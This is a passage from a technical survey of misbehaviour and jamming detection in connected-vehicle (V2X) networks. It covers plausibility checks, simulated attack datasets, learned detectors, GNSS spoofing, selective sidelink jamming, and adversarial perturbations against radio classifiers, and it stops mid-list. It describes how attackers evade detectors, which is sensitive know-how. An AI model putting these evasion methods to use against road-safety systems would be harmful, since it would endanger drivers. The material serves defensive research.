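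A learned monitor can check whether a car's reported speed fits its reported positions. It can also get evidence of the sender's location from the radio signal that carried the message, and from cameras, radar and other vehicles.

### Range rules on recorded traffic

The easiest false value to catch is one that no vehicle could have. Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, built a detector called VCADS from physical rules, without any machine learning. They ran it on 22.5 million basic safety messages from US government field tests, including the connected-vehicle pilots, in Ann Arbor, Arlington, Tampa and Wyoming. Its range rules include these:

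| Field | Accepted values | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Within 300 m of the receiver | Expected communication range |
| Speed | 0 to 42 m/s | Highest US speed limit plus 4 m/s |
| Forward acceleration or braking | Up to 10.12 m/s² | A very fast car reaching 60 mph in 2.65 s |
| Yaw rate (how fast the heading turns) | Up to about 58° a second | Tyre grip in a very tight turn |
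| Width | Up to 2.6 m | US federal law |

Ordinary traffic often broke some of these limits, even though they look generous. In Tampa, 99.8% of messages gave an elevation below sea level, probably because of a badly calibrated sensor, and 38% gave an impossible vehicle width. A monitor that treated every such message as an attack would have ignored almost every car there. In Wyoming, 38% of messages reported a position error too large to place the car in a lane. Ann Arbor's equipment was much better, with only 48 impossible speeds and 2,121 impossible accelerations in 13.1 million messages. All the recordings were of ordinary driving, so nearly all the flags must have come from faulty equipment or unsuitable rules.

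The position rule has a similar problem. LTE-V2X can reach about 600 metres, so an honest car 400 metres away would fail it.

### Checking one field against another

A false value within the accepted range may still contradict the rest of the message. Take a car travelling at speed v round a bend of radius R. Its lateral acceleration, the sideways push that its passengers feel, is v²/R. Its yaw rate ω, in radians a second, is v/R. Substituting one into the other removes the radius, which the receiver doesn't know:

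lateral acceleration ≈ v × ω

Suppose a sender drives straight at 20 m/s but reports a false yaw rate of 0.3 radians a second, about 17° a second, to make it look as if it is swerving. It reports its true lateral acceleration, which is close to zero. Both values pass their range rules, but they are inconsistent, because lateral acceleration should roughly equal speed times yaw rate, which here is 6 m/s². Honest messages don't match this equation exactly, since sensors are noisy and a road banked by 5% adds about 0.5 m/s² to what an accelerometer measures. A tolerance of 1.5 m/s² would allow for these errors and still catch the false swerve.

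VCADS applies the same principle over time by calculating speed from successive positions and acceleration from successive speeds, then comparing each result with the reported value. For one Ann Arbor car, reported and calculated speeds differed by less than 0.1 m/s on average. After the researchers inserted false emergency-braking data, the average difference rose to between 1.1 and 2.4 m/s, depending on the equation.

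The attack tests were far smaller than the recordings, using 545 messages from a single car, which the researchers altered to trigger false warnings in a receiving vehicle. VCADS did best when the altered messages made the car appear about to cross the path of a left-turning vehicle, flagging 85% to nearly 100% of false messages with a false positive rate of 3% or less. For false forward-collision warnings, it flagged about 80%, with a false positive rate of 7–11%. For false emergency braking, it flagged between 80% of messages claiming a deceleration of 4 m/s² and 97% of those claiming 13 m/s², but the false positive rate was about 20%, or about two false flags a second for each honest nearby vehicle sending ten messages a second.

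Braking is probably hard to check because calculating acceleration means dividing a change in speed by a short interval, which magnifies errors. With messages a tenth of a second apart, an error of 0.1 m/s in the change of speed becomes an error of 1 m/s² in acceleration. Over a full second, the same error adds only 0.1 m/s², while a car braking at 4 m/s² loses 4 m/s of speed. Braking is therefore much easier to check over a longer run of messages, which is one reason to use sequence models. Andrade Salazar and colleagues also acknowledge that a sender able to alter every field consistently would pass their cross-checks.

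### Where the false messages come from: VeReMi and VASP

Field recordings contain few or no known attacks, so nearly all training data for learned detectors come from simulation. van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, released the first public dataset for the purpose. It has 225 simulations of 100 seconds each in a model of Luxembourg's traffic, with between 35 and 519 vehicles, of which 10%, 20% or 30% are attackers. Every attacker in a simulation falsifies its position in the same one of five ways:

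- It always sends the same fixed position.
- It adds a fixed offset of about 290 metres to its true position.
- It sends a random position anywhere in the simulated area.
- It adds a random offset, of up to 300 metres in each direction, that changes with every message.
- It behaves normally for a while, then keeps repeating one position as if it had stopped.

The team tested four plausibility checks against these attacks, and no single check worked against every attack. A check on distance from the receiver caught most fixed and fully random positions, except when the false position was near the receiver. A check of claimed speed against distance travelled was better at catching random offsets. It was useless against the fixed offset, because a car that shifts its whole reported path 290 metres sideways still reports the right movement from one message to the next. About 30% of the check's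 alarms for that attack were correct, the same as random guessing with 30% attackers. A third check, for cars that had hardly moved, suited the false stop, and a fourth, for cars that appeared suddenly nearby, never did better than the others.

Simulated cars in VeReMi send only one message a second. When an honest driver brakes at 6 m/s² for a traffic light, the car's average speed between two messages is 3 m/s higher than the speed reported in the second, enough to fail the strictest version of the speed check. At the American rate of ten messages a second, the difference would be 0.3 m/s. Scores on VeReMi may therefore understate how well simple rules would work on real traffic.

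VeReMi *Extension* (2020) added realistic sensor errors, false speeds, delayed and replayed messages, and Sybil attacks. VeReMi *NextGen* (2026), by Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, moved the simulation to Ingolstadt in Germany. It includes city streets and motorways, with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers. Its 15 attacks include feigned braking, reversed heading and mirrored positions. It also provides fixed training and test sets from separate parts of the map.

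| Dataset | Types of misbehaviour | Share of attackers | Records signal strength | Fixed test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi | 5 | 10, 20 or 30% | Yes | No |
| VeReMi Extension | 19 | 30% | No | No |
| VeReMi NextGen | 15 | 20% | No | Yes |

Using separate map areas for training and testing matters more than the number of attacks. In the older datasets, a model can train and test on the same few streets and learn the street map instead of how cars move. Hermann and colleagues found attacks in NextGen harder to detect than those in the Extension, but they changed too many things at once to show how much of the difference comes from separating the map areas.

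All three datasets have far more attackers than any real road, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false in real traffic than in these tests. NextGen's attacks are also edits to a finished recording, as *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes. This makes new attacks easy to add, but no car in the recording brakes or swerves because of a false message.

The widest range of attacks comes from *VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023), Qualcomm software that adds 68 attacks to a traffic simulator, including attacks on the warnings for emergency braking and for collisions at junctions. Attackers in VASP can mix false messages with true ones at random, whereas those in the first two VeReMi datasets lie continuously. They can also create ghost vehicles, which exist only as messages. In one attack, a ghost appears at the edge of radio range, drives plausibly towards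 its target to build up a normal history, and then brakes just in front of the target.

Ansari and colleagues detected 37 of the 68 attacks well, with both precision and recall of at least 80%. They detected 6 moderately, including the approaching ghost, and 25 poorly. The count of 37 overstates the result, because 15 of those attacks falsify only the vehicle's dimensions. They also scored each attack using the detector that did best on it, but a car on the road would have to choose a detector without knowing the attack. Researchers who don't want to run the simulator can use the ready-made VASP dataset in *MisbehaviorX* (Shahriar, 2024), which contains traffic from Boston.

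### Learning from a run of messages

Most learned detectors prepare their input in much the same way. *MistralBSM* (2024), which adapts a language model to the task, and *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) together illustrate the steps:

1. Group the received messages by sender identity and put them in order of arrival.
2. Keep the useful fields. *Knowledge Transfer* used six: time, identity, position, speed, acceleration and heading.
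3. Cut each sender's messages into windows. A window of 20 covers two seconds at the American rate.
4. For training, label each message by comparing what the car sent with what it was really doing, which the simulator records.

A model then processes the whole window of messages. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes them one at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can compare each message directly with any other. Either can detect a pattern that doesn't show up in any two messages alone, such as a car whose reported speed is always slightly too low for the distance it covers.

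When a car changes its short-lived certificate, its identity changes too, so the monitor has to start grouping its messages again from an empty window. An honest car that has just changed identity therefore looks the same as a ghost that has just appeared.

Classifiers trained on labelled attacks may miss attacks that nobody simulated. Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos avoid labels in *PAMPOS* (2026), a transformer that trains only on honest journeys and learns to predict each car's next message. Where the prediction and the real message differ, the model divides the error in each field by its normal size, and bases the anomaly score on the largest results:

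zⱼ = |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| / σⱼ

Here xⱼ is the reported value of field j, x̂ⱼ is the prediction, and σⱼ is the typical error for honest cars. If the model predicts a speed of 20 m/s, the message gives 16 m/s, and honest errors are around 0.4 m/s, the speed field scores 10. If the other five fields each score 0.5, the average over all six is only about 2, which largely hides the false speed. The average of the two largest scores is above 5. The largest errors also show which field is probably false, which would help an authority judge a report.

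Kalogiannis, Hussain and Papadimitratos tested PAMPOS on 19 attack types, none of which it had seen in training. In principle, a fixed offset can still fool it, because the next message is equally easy to predict if the false path is as smooth as the true one.

Transformers have also been used for platoons, where vehicles drive close together under shared control, as in *Attention in Motion* (Kalogiannis, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). In *Physics Joins AI*, Ghiro, Franceschini and Lo Cigno (2026) combine a learned check with a check of physical consistency, and report very good results on VeReMi and in a simulated motorway platoon. They argue that the checks should be as independent as possible. This is sensible, since a second detector adds little if it fails on the same messages as the first.

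### A detector for incomplete data

Real message streams have gaps when a sensor fails, a field is marked "unavailable", or a building blocks several messages in a row. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, studied how such gaps affect a detector meant for a roadside computer.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of decisions and learns from the reward that follows each one. This agent sees a window of messages together with its own recent decisions, and decides whether to flag the sender. It gains a reward for a correct decision and loses some for a mistake, with a missed attack costing more than a false alarm. An LSTM estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes decision a in situation s. After each decision, training corrects the estimate:

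Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the decisions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how large each correction is, and γ sets how much future rewards count. But in a recorded dataset, flagging a car doesn't change what the car sends next. The agent's decisions affect only its own later input, so the method is close to an ordinary sequence classifier with a higher penalty for missed attacks.

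Sedar and Kalalas compared it with XGBoost on the same windows. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The scores below are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. For the right-hand columns, the researchers deleted 20% of all values at random.

| Attack | Agent, complete data | XGBoost, complete data | Agent, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
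|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Fixed offset | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

When data were missing, the agent outperformed XGBoost on three of the five attacks, although Sedar and Kalalas conclude that it does so consistently. With random gaps, the two performed equally well on fixed positions, and XGBoost was slightly better on random speeds. When the chance of a gap depended on the values of other fields, XGBoost's lead on random speeds grew to 0.96 against 0.81. Overall, the agent performed better with patterned gaps than with random ones, and its F1 at 20% missing stayed between 0.80 and 0.93.

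The score of 0.98 for the fixed-offset attack is surprising, because the attack leaves a car's movement looking normal, so the agent must have used some other clue. It may have learned where the simulated roads are and flagged cars whose reported positions passed through buildings. A real monitor with a good map could do the same, but a model that had memorised one district of Luxembourg would fail elsewhere. Testing the agent on NextGen's separate map areas would show whether its detection depends on a memorised district.

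An attacker could also exploit the gaps. Sedar and Kalalas filled them with values close to the average for honest cars, but shifted the values in the fields that naturally vary most. For the random-speed attack, this evaded the agent in 58–78% of attempts and XGBoost in at most 35%. The agent's overall accuracy was still around 90%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In another test, they overwrote values in complete data. The agent's F1 fell gradually from 1.00 to 0.93, while XGBoost's dropped suddenly from 0.98 to 0.83, mostly because XGBoost began flagging honest messages.

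Both attacks need only basic statistics about normal data, not access to the model's internals, but they assume that the attacker can write into the data the detector receives. A sender can put anything in its own messages, but it can't fill a gap in the data that a building causes at someone else's receiver, so these evasion rates don't carry over to the road.

### Checking the sender against the radio signal

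A ghost vehicle's messages can be perfectly consistent, but a real radio somewhere has to transmit them. In open space, signal strength falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a sender 200 metres away claims to be 50 metres away, its signal is 12 decibels weaker than expected at 50 metres.

A lorry in the way can easily weaken a signal by as much, so one weak reading proves little. A sender can also turn up its power by 12 decibels, which is why Andrade Salazar and colleagues consider signal strength an unstable indicator. A second receiver makes the deception harder. Suppose the real transmitter is 50 metres from the second receiver and the false position is 200 metres from it. To match the false position there, the sender would have to reduce its power by 12 decibels. A single broadcast from an ordinary antenna can't be both stronger and weaker, so comparing readings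 from the two receivers can expose a false position that might seem plausible at either one alone. Signal strength can reveal Sybil attacks in a similar way, because the signals of twenty supposed cars that share one antenna strengthen and weaken together.

A graph neural network is well suited to learning such comparisons. It represents vehicles or receivers as linked points, and each point repeatedly combines its own measurements with those of the points it is linked to. Greco, Sohail and Marchese (2025), in *Detection of C-V2X Spoofing Attacks using Physical Layer Features*, paired one with a second network that looks for suspicious changes in position. They tested the system in a Python simulation and report high accuracy for the spoofing scenarios they modelled, all of which rely on patterns in signal strength. They list the amount of data and computing the system needs as remaining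 difficulties. In a simulation, signal strength varies with distance according to a formula the designer chose, but on a real street the relationship is much less regular. Pooling measurements also creates a new risk, because a dishonest vehicle could contribute false readings.

The direction of a signal is harder to fake than its strength. A receiver with two antennas side by side can calculate the angle of arrival from how much later the wave reaches one antenna than the other. An error of 5° in the angle shifts the estimated position by about 9 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is accurate enough to notice that a car supposedly on the road ahead is transmitting from a side street, but not to tell which lane it is in. Reflections from buildings can also make a signal arrive from the wrong direction.

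A receiver can check a claimed speed against the Doppler shift of the signal. If a parked sender claims to be driving towards the receiver at 30 m/s, its signal lacks the shift of about 590 Hz that this speed would produce. However, no two radios are tuned identically, and a transmitter tuned one part in a million too high adds 5,900 Hz, ten times the missing shift. Changes in the frequency over time are therefore more useful. When a car drives past, the frequency received from it drops as it goes from approaching to receding, and a fixed tuning error does not affect the size of the drop.

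An attacker with enough equipment can manipulate both kinds of measurement. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (2025) simulates an attack on roadside units that sense vehicles from radio echoes. The attacker controls a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel that can alter the waves it reflects. The panel changed the apparent Doppler shift, which caused the roadside unit to misjudge the vehicle's speed and direction. The effect largely disappeared when the unit aimed its beam close to the vehicle's true direction, but could be severe when the beam was off target.

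*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) proposes detecting this attack by examining the echo before the roadside unit calculates a position or speed from it. The detector needs about 112,000 arithmetic operations, far fewer than the LSTMs it was compared with, and has competitive accuracy. The tests included panel sizes that were absent from training. They used echoes at a roadside unit, so they don't directly measure how well a car could check the sender of a safety message.

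The original VeReMi dataset records signal strength for each message, but the Extension and NextGen do not, so researchers can't test a signal-strength check on the most realistic of the three.

### When the satellite receiver is deceived

In satellite spoofing, the sender is honest and the car transmits from its true location. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several faint signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate at higher power. The car then signs and broadcasts the resulting false position, along with a correct speed and yaw rate from its own sensors.

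Other cars may find little wrong with the reported positions. Suppose a spoofer moves a car's position sideways by half a metre a second while the car drives at 20 m/s. The speed calculated from the reported positions is 20.006 m/s, and the direction of travel is off by 1.4°. After 40 seconds the car appears 20 metres to the side of its true path. If the spoofer then holds that error steady, the result is VeReMi's fixed offset, which the speed check can't detect.

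A car whose position is being spoofed has better evidence of the attack, including the satellite signals it receives. Genuine signals arrive from many directions, but a simple spoofer sends all its imitations from one antenna, so they arrive from the same direction and tend to strengthen and fade together. A classifier can combine these signs with others, such as unusually high power or a sudden jump in the receiver's clock.

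Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, provide a position estimate that no radio signal can influence, but their errors build up quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimate 2.5 metres out after ten seconds and 90 metres out after a minute. Inertial sensors are good at detecting a sudden jump in position but poor at detecting a slow drift, unless wheel-speed sensors or a map correct them. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses a clustering method that treats isolated data points as outliers, with an adaptive threshold.

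A camera gives the car another independent source of evidence. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a model that interprets images and text together. The model uses the front camera view and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw rate to identify the car's manoeuvre, then compares it with the manoeuvre that the satellite positions imply. If the camera shows a left turn and the positions show a right turn, one of them is wrong. Running such a large model continuously would take a lot of computation, so the system calls it only when the car's own sensors suggest a change of manoeuvre.

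The researchers drove an instrumented car on public roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, to collect test data from a region absent from the training set. They then altered the recorded positions to simulate three attacks: a turn in the wrong direction, a position that freezes while the car keeps moving, and a position that drifts slowly while the car stands still. No false signal reached the satellite receiver, so the tests don't include the brief loss of position or the power changes that might accompany a real attack. All three attacks also change the car's apparent manoeuvre. The method would probably miss a steady sideways offset on a straight road, because the apparent manoeuvre stays the same.

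Roadside units and neighbouring cars can observe the vehicle from outside. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Joint GPS Spoofing and Jamming Detection* (2023) describes an early example, a detector that its authors believed was the first to look for both attacks together. The roadside unit reports jamming if both the radio signal and the reported path depart from its predictions, and satellite spoofing if only the path does. Each alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average mismatch in normal training data.

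In simulation, the detector found jammers almost every time across a hundredfold range of power, and found spoofers with high probability and no false alarms. The simulation had only two vehicles, which followed paths recorded at one four-way junction, and it used a 2 GHz signal instead of the V2X band. The 2025 and 2026 detectors use richer sensors and, in Tuscaloosa, real roads, but they cover only satellite spoofing.

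Several cars together can detect a spoofer that none of them would notice alone. A simple spoofer sends the same signals to every receiver within reach, so they all calculate the same position. Three cars spread over 60 metres of road would then report the same position, while radar in any of them would show a normal gap to the car in front.

A car with a false position can also misjudge its neighbours, because it checks their messages against its own position. If that position is 20 metres out, every honest car nearby will seem to report a position 20 metres from where radar detects it. A monitor that judges senders one at a time might flag them all. Comparing the errors first would show that they all have the same size and direction, which suggests that the car's own position is wrong.

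## How can a jammer avoid detection, and what stops it?

Most of the jammers tested so far were not designed to avoid detection. To avoid it, an attacker can jam rarely, or jam only chosen messages, so that the losses look like ordinary ones. The attacker can also add an adversarial perturbation to the jamming signal that makes the model classify a jammed channel as normal. Jamming selectively requires no knowledge of the model, and researchers have done it successfully against commercial V2X radios. Researchers have studied adversarial perturbations more, but nearly all of that work used simulations or other kinds of radio.

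### Jamming one car on the sidelink

A sidelink reservation lets every listener predict when a car will transmit next. In *Towards Protecting 5G Sidelink Scheduling in C-V2X Against Intelligent DoS Attacks*, Twardokus and Rahbari used these predictions to jam only one chosen car's safety messages. Each message includes a small control field that receivers need to decode the rest. Their jammer transmits only on top of that field, which occupies a tenth of the message's bandwidth, and receivers lose the whole message.

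In a laboratory test, two commercial LTE-V2X units, one of them the target, stood a metre apart, with the jammer two metres from both. Without jamming, more than 99.85% of the target's messages reached the other unit. Within two seconds of the attack starting, delivery fell below 10% and stayed there, while the other unit's messages got through almost as before. In a motorway simulation, the jammer followed its target in the same lane. It blocked just over 90% of messages from 5 metres behind and about 80% from 25 metres.

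*Security Analysis of 5G NR Device-to-Device Sidelink Communications* (2025) describes forging sidelink control fields as difficult because it requires advanced radio equipment and millisecond timing. Destroying a control field also requires good timing, but the jammer's signal doesn't have to contain anything valid.

A monitor that tracks delivery over the whole channel has little chance of detecting this attack. The simulated motorway had about 71 vehicles, which together sent 710 messages a second. Blocking nine of the target's ten messages each second lowers overall delivery by only 1.3 percentage points. With 100 vehicles on the same road, ordinary losses are already about 10%, and the monitor also has to estimate how many messages it should have received.

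Twardokus and Rahbari therefore calculate delivery separately for each millisecond of the repeating tenth-of-a-second cycle. At most two standard messages fit into a millisecond, so blocking one car's messages cuts delivery there by half or more. Their detector uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups similar measurements and treats isolated ones as outliers. A group needs at least 30 similar measurements, which take three seconds to collect. Since a car moves to a new slot after at most 15 messages, the low readings from a jammed slot can't form a group, and the detector counts them as outliers.

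In simulation, this detector had 80% recall with a 25% false positive rate. Twardokus and Rahbari call that reasonable for so little data, and leave open what should happen after an alarm. That false positive rate is far too high for a safety function. If one monitoring period in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 300 would be caused by an attack. They also trained an LSTM on 1,000 simulated samples, but at 90% recall its false positive rate was 75%, compared with 40% for the clustering method. Raising an alarm at random 90% of the time would give 90% for both recall and false positive rate, so the LSTM had learned very little.

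A car near the target might do better by counting the messages missing from each neighbour. If one in ten messages from a neighbour 20 metres ahead in plain view is normally lost, the chance of losing ten in a row is one in ten billion. But a lorry pulling in between, a failed radio or a change of certificate would also end the messages from that sender, and a monitor that treated silence as a fault might flag the victim. The count also fails if the jammer starts before the two cars come within range of each other, because the receiving car has then never had a message from the other. Its camera would show the other car, but the silence would not look unusual, because almost no cars on the road send messages at present.

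### Crowding the channel without jamming anyone

Twardokus and Rahbari's second attack misleads other cars' schedulers rather than jamming their messages directly. Before choosing a slot, a sidelink radio listens for at least a second and avoids slots that seem occupied. The attacker transmits at normal power, but more often than an ordinary car and in changing slots. Nearby radios mistake these transmissions for the reservations of several cars and crowd into the rest of the channel, where their messages collide.

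In a simulation with 100 vehicles on two kilometres of motorway, a simple version of the attack cut overall delivery from 90% to 78%. A version that first spent a tenth of a second recording other cars' reservations cut it to 63%. With 200 vehicles, delivery was 75% without an attack, and the two versions cut it to 43% and 22%. In an outdoor test, the simple version cut delivery from about 42% to just over 5%. The low starting point came from weak transmitters and poor satellite timing, so the test shows that the attack works on real radios but not how much damage it would do in traffic.

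The attacker is hard to identify because three transmissions from one anonymous sender look the same as one from each of three cars, so Twardokus and Rahbari look for the attack's effect on the channel. In their simulation, the share of the channel in use stayed near 70% in normal traffic but fell below 40% within ten seconds of the attack. A straight line fitted to the measurements showed the decline within about two seconds. They give no false positive rate, and the simulated traffic was so steady that any change looked suspicious. On a real road, channel use also falls when a queue clears. Monitoring message delivery as well would probably help, since delivery usually improves as a channel empties, but in this attack both fall.

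Changes to scheduling work better than either detector. In simulation, repeating every message once in an unpredictable slot kept the target's delivery above 95% during selective jamming, and cutting the listening period to a tenth of a second kept overall delivery above 85% during the crowding attack. The benefit of a shorter listening period may not last, because *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X-Enabled Road Safety* (2026) describes an attacker who gets round it. The latest sidelink rules already give most weight to the last tenth of a second, but they also let a radio reserve slots as little as a millisecond apart, so an attacker can fill even a short listening period. Other researchers are working on the radios themselves. *Vehicle Speed-Aware Jammer-Resilient Receiver for Multi-User MIMO V2X Systems* describes a receiver that filters out stationary jammers, and *How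 to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a transmitter that learns to change channel and power.

### Jammers that adapt to the detector

The sidelink attacks follow a fixed plan, but a more capable jammer would notice when it had been caught and try something else. Kim and Chung (2022) anticipated this for vehicular networks in *VANET Jamming and Adversarial Attack Defense for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They trained a support vector machine for a roadside unit to detect jamming from signal strength, signal-to-noise ratio and two measures of how many messages vehicles and the unit managed to send and deliver. On a public dataset for DSRC, the older Wi-Fi-based radio, it was right 99.2% of the time with about ten vehicles and 95.3% with more than 80. The errors lay close to the boundary between "jammed" and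 "normal", and they expected an evolving jammer to aim for that region.

They imitated such a jammer by moving recorded jamming data towards the region at random, and accuracy was then 96%. Their defence uses DBSCAN to remove ambiguous points before classification, after which precision rose to 100%. This improvement is less useful than it looks, because the removed points are the ones the jammer was trying to produce. A monitor on the road can't skip the seconds that are hard to classify. If it ignores them, the jammer avoids detection, and if it treats them as attacks, honest traffic near the boundary will cause false alarms.

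Kim and Chung also argue that a jammer can't fully control the signal-to-noise ratio, since its own signal counts as noise. This is true of any jammed message that the receiver still measures. But the selective sidelink jammer destroys the message's control field, so the receiver may get no usable measurement from it, and the ratio for every other message stays normal.

In September 2026, Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, went further and let the jammer learn. They simulated a general radio link with 64 channels, not a vehicular one. When the receiver's detector raises an alarm, sender and receiver hop to another channel. The jammer can't observe the detector, but it can tell from the sender's signal whether the sender has left the channel, and infers from this whether the detector caught it. It also overhears the receiver's acknowledgements, which show how many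 transmissions failed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its choices to maximise the reward

R = (1 − A) − ζ·g

where A is the share of transmissions that the receiver acknowledged, g is 1 if the jammer infers that the detector caught it and 0 otherwise, and ζ sets how much it values stealth. Suppose strong jamming blocks 90% of transmissions with an 80% chance of detection, while weak jamming blocks 50% with a 10% chance. With ζ = 1, the average rewards are 0.1 and 0.4, so the jammer learns to use low power. With ζ = 0.2, they are 0.74 and 0.48, and it uses high power.

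The jammer was 33% more effective and 67% stealthier than an earlier learning jammer. Aissou and colleagues also designed a detector for attacks it had not seen in training. It compares the energy readings from all channels and time slots with one another, then starts a new group if the overall pattern is not close to any known group. It detected the learning jammer with a probability of 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for an existing method of recognising unknown jammers.

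These probabilities are reported without a false positive rate, and a detector that always raised an alarm would score 1. The jammer also seems to have been trained against a simpler detector than the one that later caught it, so a jammer trained against the new detector might do better. The tests also don't cover a weakness in how the detector keeps learning in use. Each new pattern assigned to a group pulls the group's centre towards it, so a jammer could start just inside the "normal" group and gradually shift what counts as normal.

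A jammer on the road would have less feedback to learn from. LTE-V2X safety broadcasts have no acknowledgements to overhear, and the 30 MHz reserved in the United States leaves little room for channel hopping, so a car's radio wouldn't change channel and reveal that its monitor had raised an alarm. An attacker who bought a car with the same monitor could still train the jammer against it beforehand.

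### Getting a perturbation through the air

Shaping the signal to mislead a model is harder by radio than on a computer. A jammer can't add a perturbation directly to the model's input. It can only transmit one, and what the receiver gets is

r(t) = H₁·x(t) + H₂·δ(t − τ) + n(t)

where x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation and n is noise. H₁ and H₂ describe what the two paths through the air do to each signal, and τ is the timing error between them. The attacker chooses only δ. It has to estimate H₂, although only the receiver can measure it directly.

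For vehicles, H₂ changes very quickly. The wavelength at 5.9 GHz is about 5 centimetres. If the length of the path from attacker to receiver changes by half of that, the perturbation arrives with its sign reversed and pushes the model in roughly the opposite direction. A car approaching a parked attacker at 30 m/s covers that distance in less than a millisecond. This seriously hinders attacks on a model that uses raw radio samples, but matters much less if the model uses only signal power, which doesn't depend on the sign.

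*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) measured several of these effects in simulation. Its models identify the type of a signal, such as Wi-Fi or 5G, and don't detect jamming. One model was about 91% accurate without an attack, and the table shows how its accuracy under attack depended on what the attacker knew. The single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the model's output.

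| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under the single-step attack | Accuracy under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| The design, but not the trained weights | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| The layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| Only the general type of network | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing | 48.4% | 77.0% |

DeepFool was the stronger attack when the attacker had full knowledge of the model but the weaker one otherwise, probably because it fits its changes closely to one model. In the last row, its perturbations also had less power. A carmaker's monitor may therefore withstand attacks developed on a substitute model but still fail against someone who has extracted the real model from a car.

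Shifting the perturbation by one sample in a window of 512 also weakened the single-step attack considerably. On a 10 MHz V2X channel, a sample lasts a ten-millionth of a second. The shifted perturbation still did more harm than random noise of the same power, as did a perturbation missing 300 of its 512 samples. On a second set of signals, a weak perturbation shifted by more than ten samples did no more harm than noise.

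An attacker can avoid most of the timing problem by preparing one waveform that works on many inputs. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, did this over the air against models that recognise drones from spectrograms. Their waveforms reliably reduced detection of the target drone while the models continued to detect others. *SATversary* (2025) reports a similar result for models that identify satellites from small peculiarities in their signals. Its optimised jamming signals worked largely regardless of the message or transmitter, so an attacker could prepare them in advance. Neither test involved vehicles or a jamming detector, but the results make it unsafe to assume a real radio channel will destroy a perturbation.

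Unlike a signal that only needs to be disguised, however, a hidden jammer must also keep blocking messages. A safety message needs a margin of roughly 10 decibels over interference, so the jammer's signal must arrive no more than about 10 decibels below the message. Zhang and colleagues treat a perturbation as hidden when it is more than 10 decibels weaker than the legitimate signal, so by their measure, one weak enough to hide would usually be too weak to jam. A jammer that attacks only the control field needs this power for only a small part of the time and bandwidth, so changing behaviour and shaping the signal would work well together.

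The usual defence for the model is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. It chooses the model's weights θ by solving

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

The inner step finds the perturbation that causes the largest loss L for an input x with true label y, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Learning for Air Transportation Communication Jamming*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to a model that sorts jamming of air-traffic radio into seven types. A receiver that misidentified the jammer could choose the wrong countermeasure. The researchers' simulations assume perfectly synchronised sampling, and they note that defences tend to work only against particular attacks.

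A model trained against weak perturbations may fail against strong ones, and training against strong ones can make it less accurate on normal signals. Zhang and colleagues therefore train several classifiers, each for a different perturbation strength, and use another network to estimate the strength and choose which classifier to use. They report accuracy 30–50% higher than with conventional adversarial training, again in simulation.

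### How CITADEL combines three anomaly signals

*CITADEL*, from June 2026, is the most thorough published test of a jamming detector against such attacks, though it covers factory Wi-Fi, not vehicles. Five fixed sensor nodes stood in a 4 by 5 metre laboratory room set up to resemble part of a factory. About four times a second, each node recorded how the radio path altered the 52 subcarriers of a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi channel. The detector examines 32 of these measurements at a time, spanning about eight seconds.

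The first stage is a very small neural network that runs on the sensor node and decides which windows look suspicious. It forwards every window with a known type of jamming and 8.6% of normal ones. The second stage runs on a more powerful computer and has two parts. A classifier labels each window as normal or as constant, sweeping or pulsed jamming, where sweeping means that the jammer moves across a range of frequencies. Alongside it, three signals measure how unusual the window is:

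- **Reconstruction.** An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the window, but in between a second network shifts the compressed version towards patterns from training. The classifier then labels the original and the rebuilt version. The signal is large if the two sets of class probabilities differ.
- **Energy.** This is high when the classifier gives no class a strong score.
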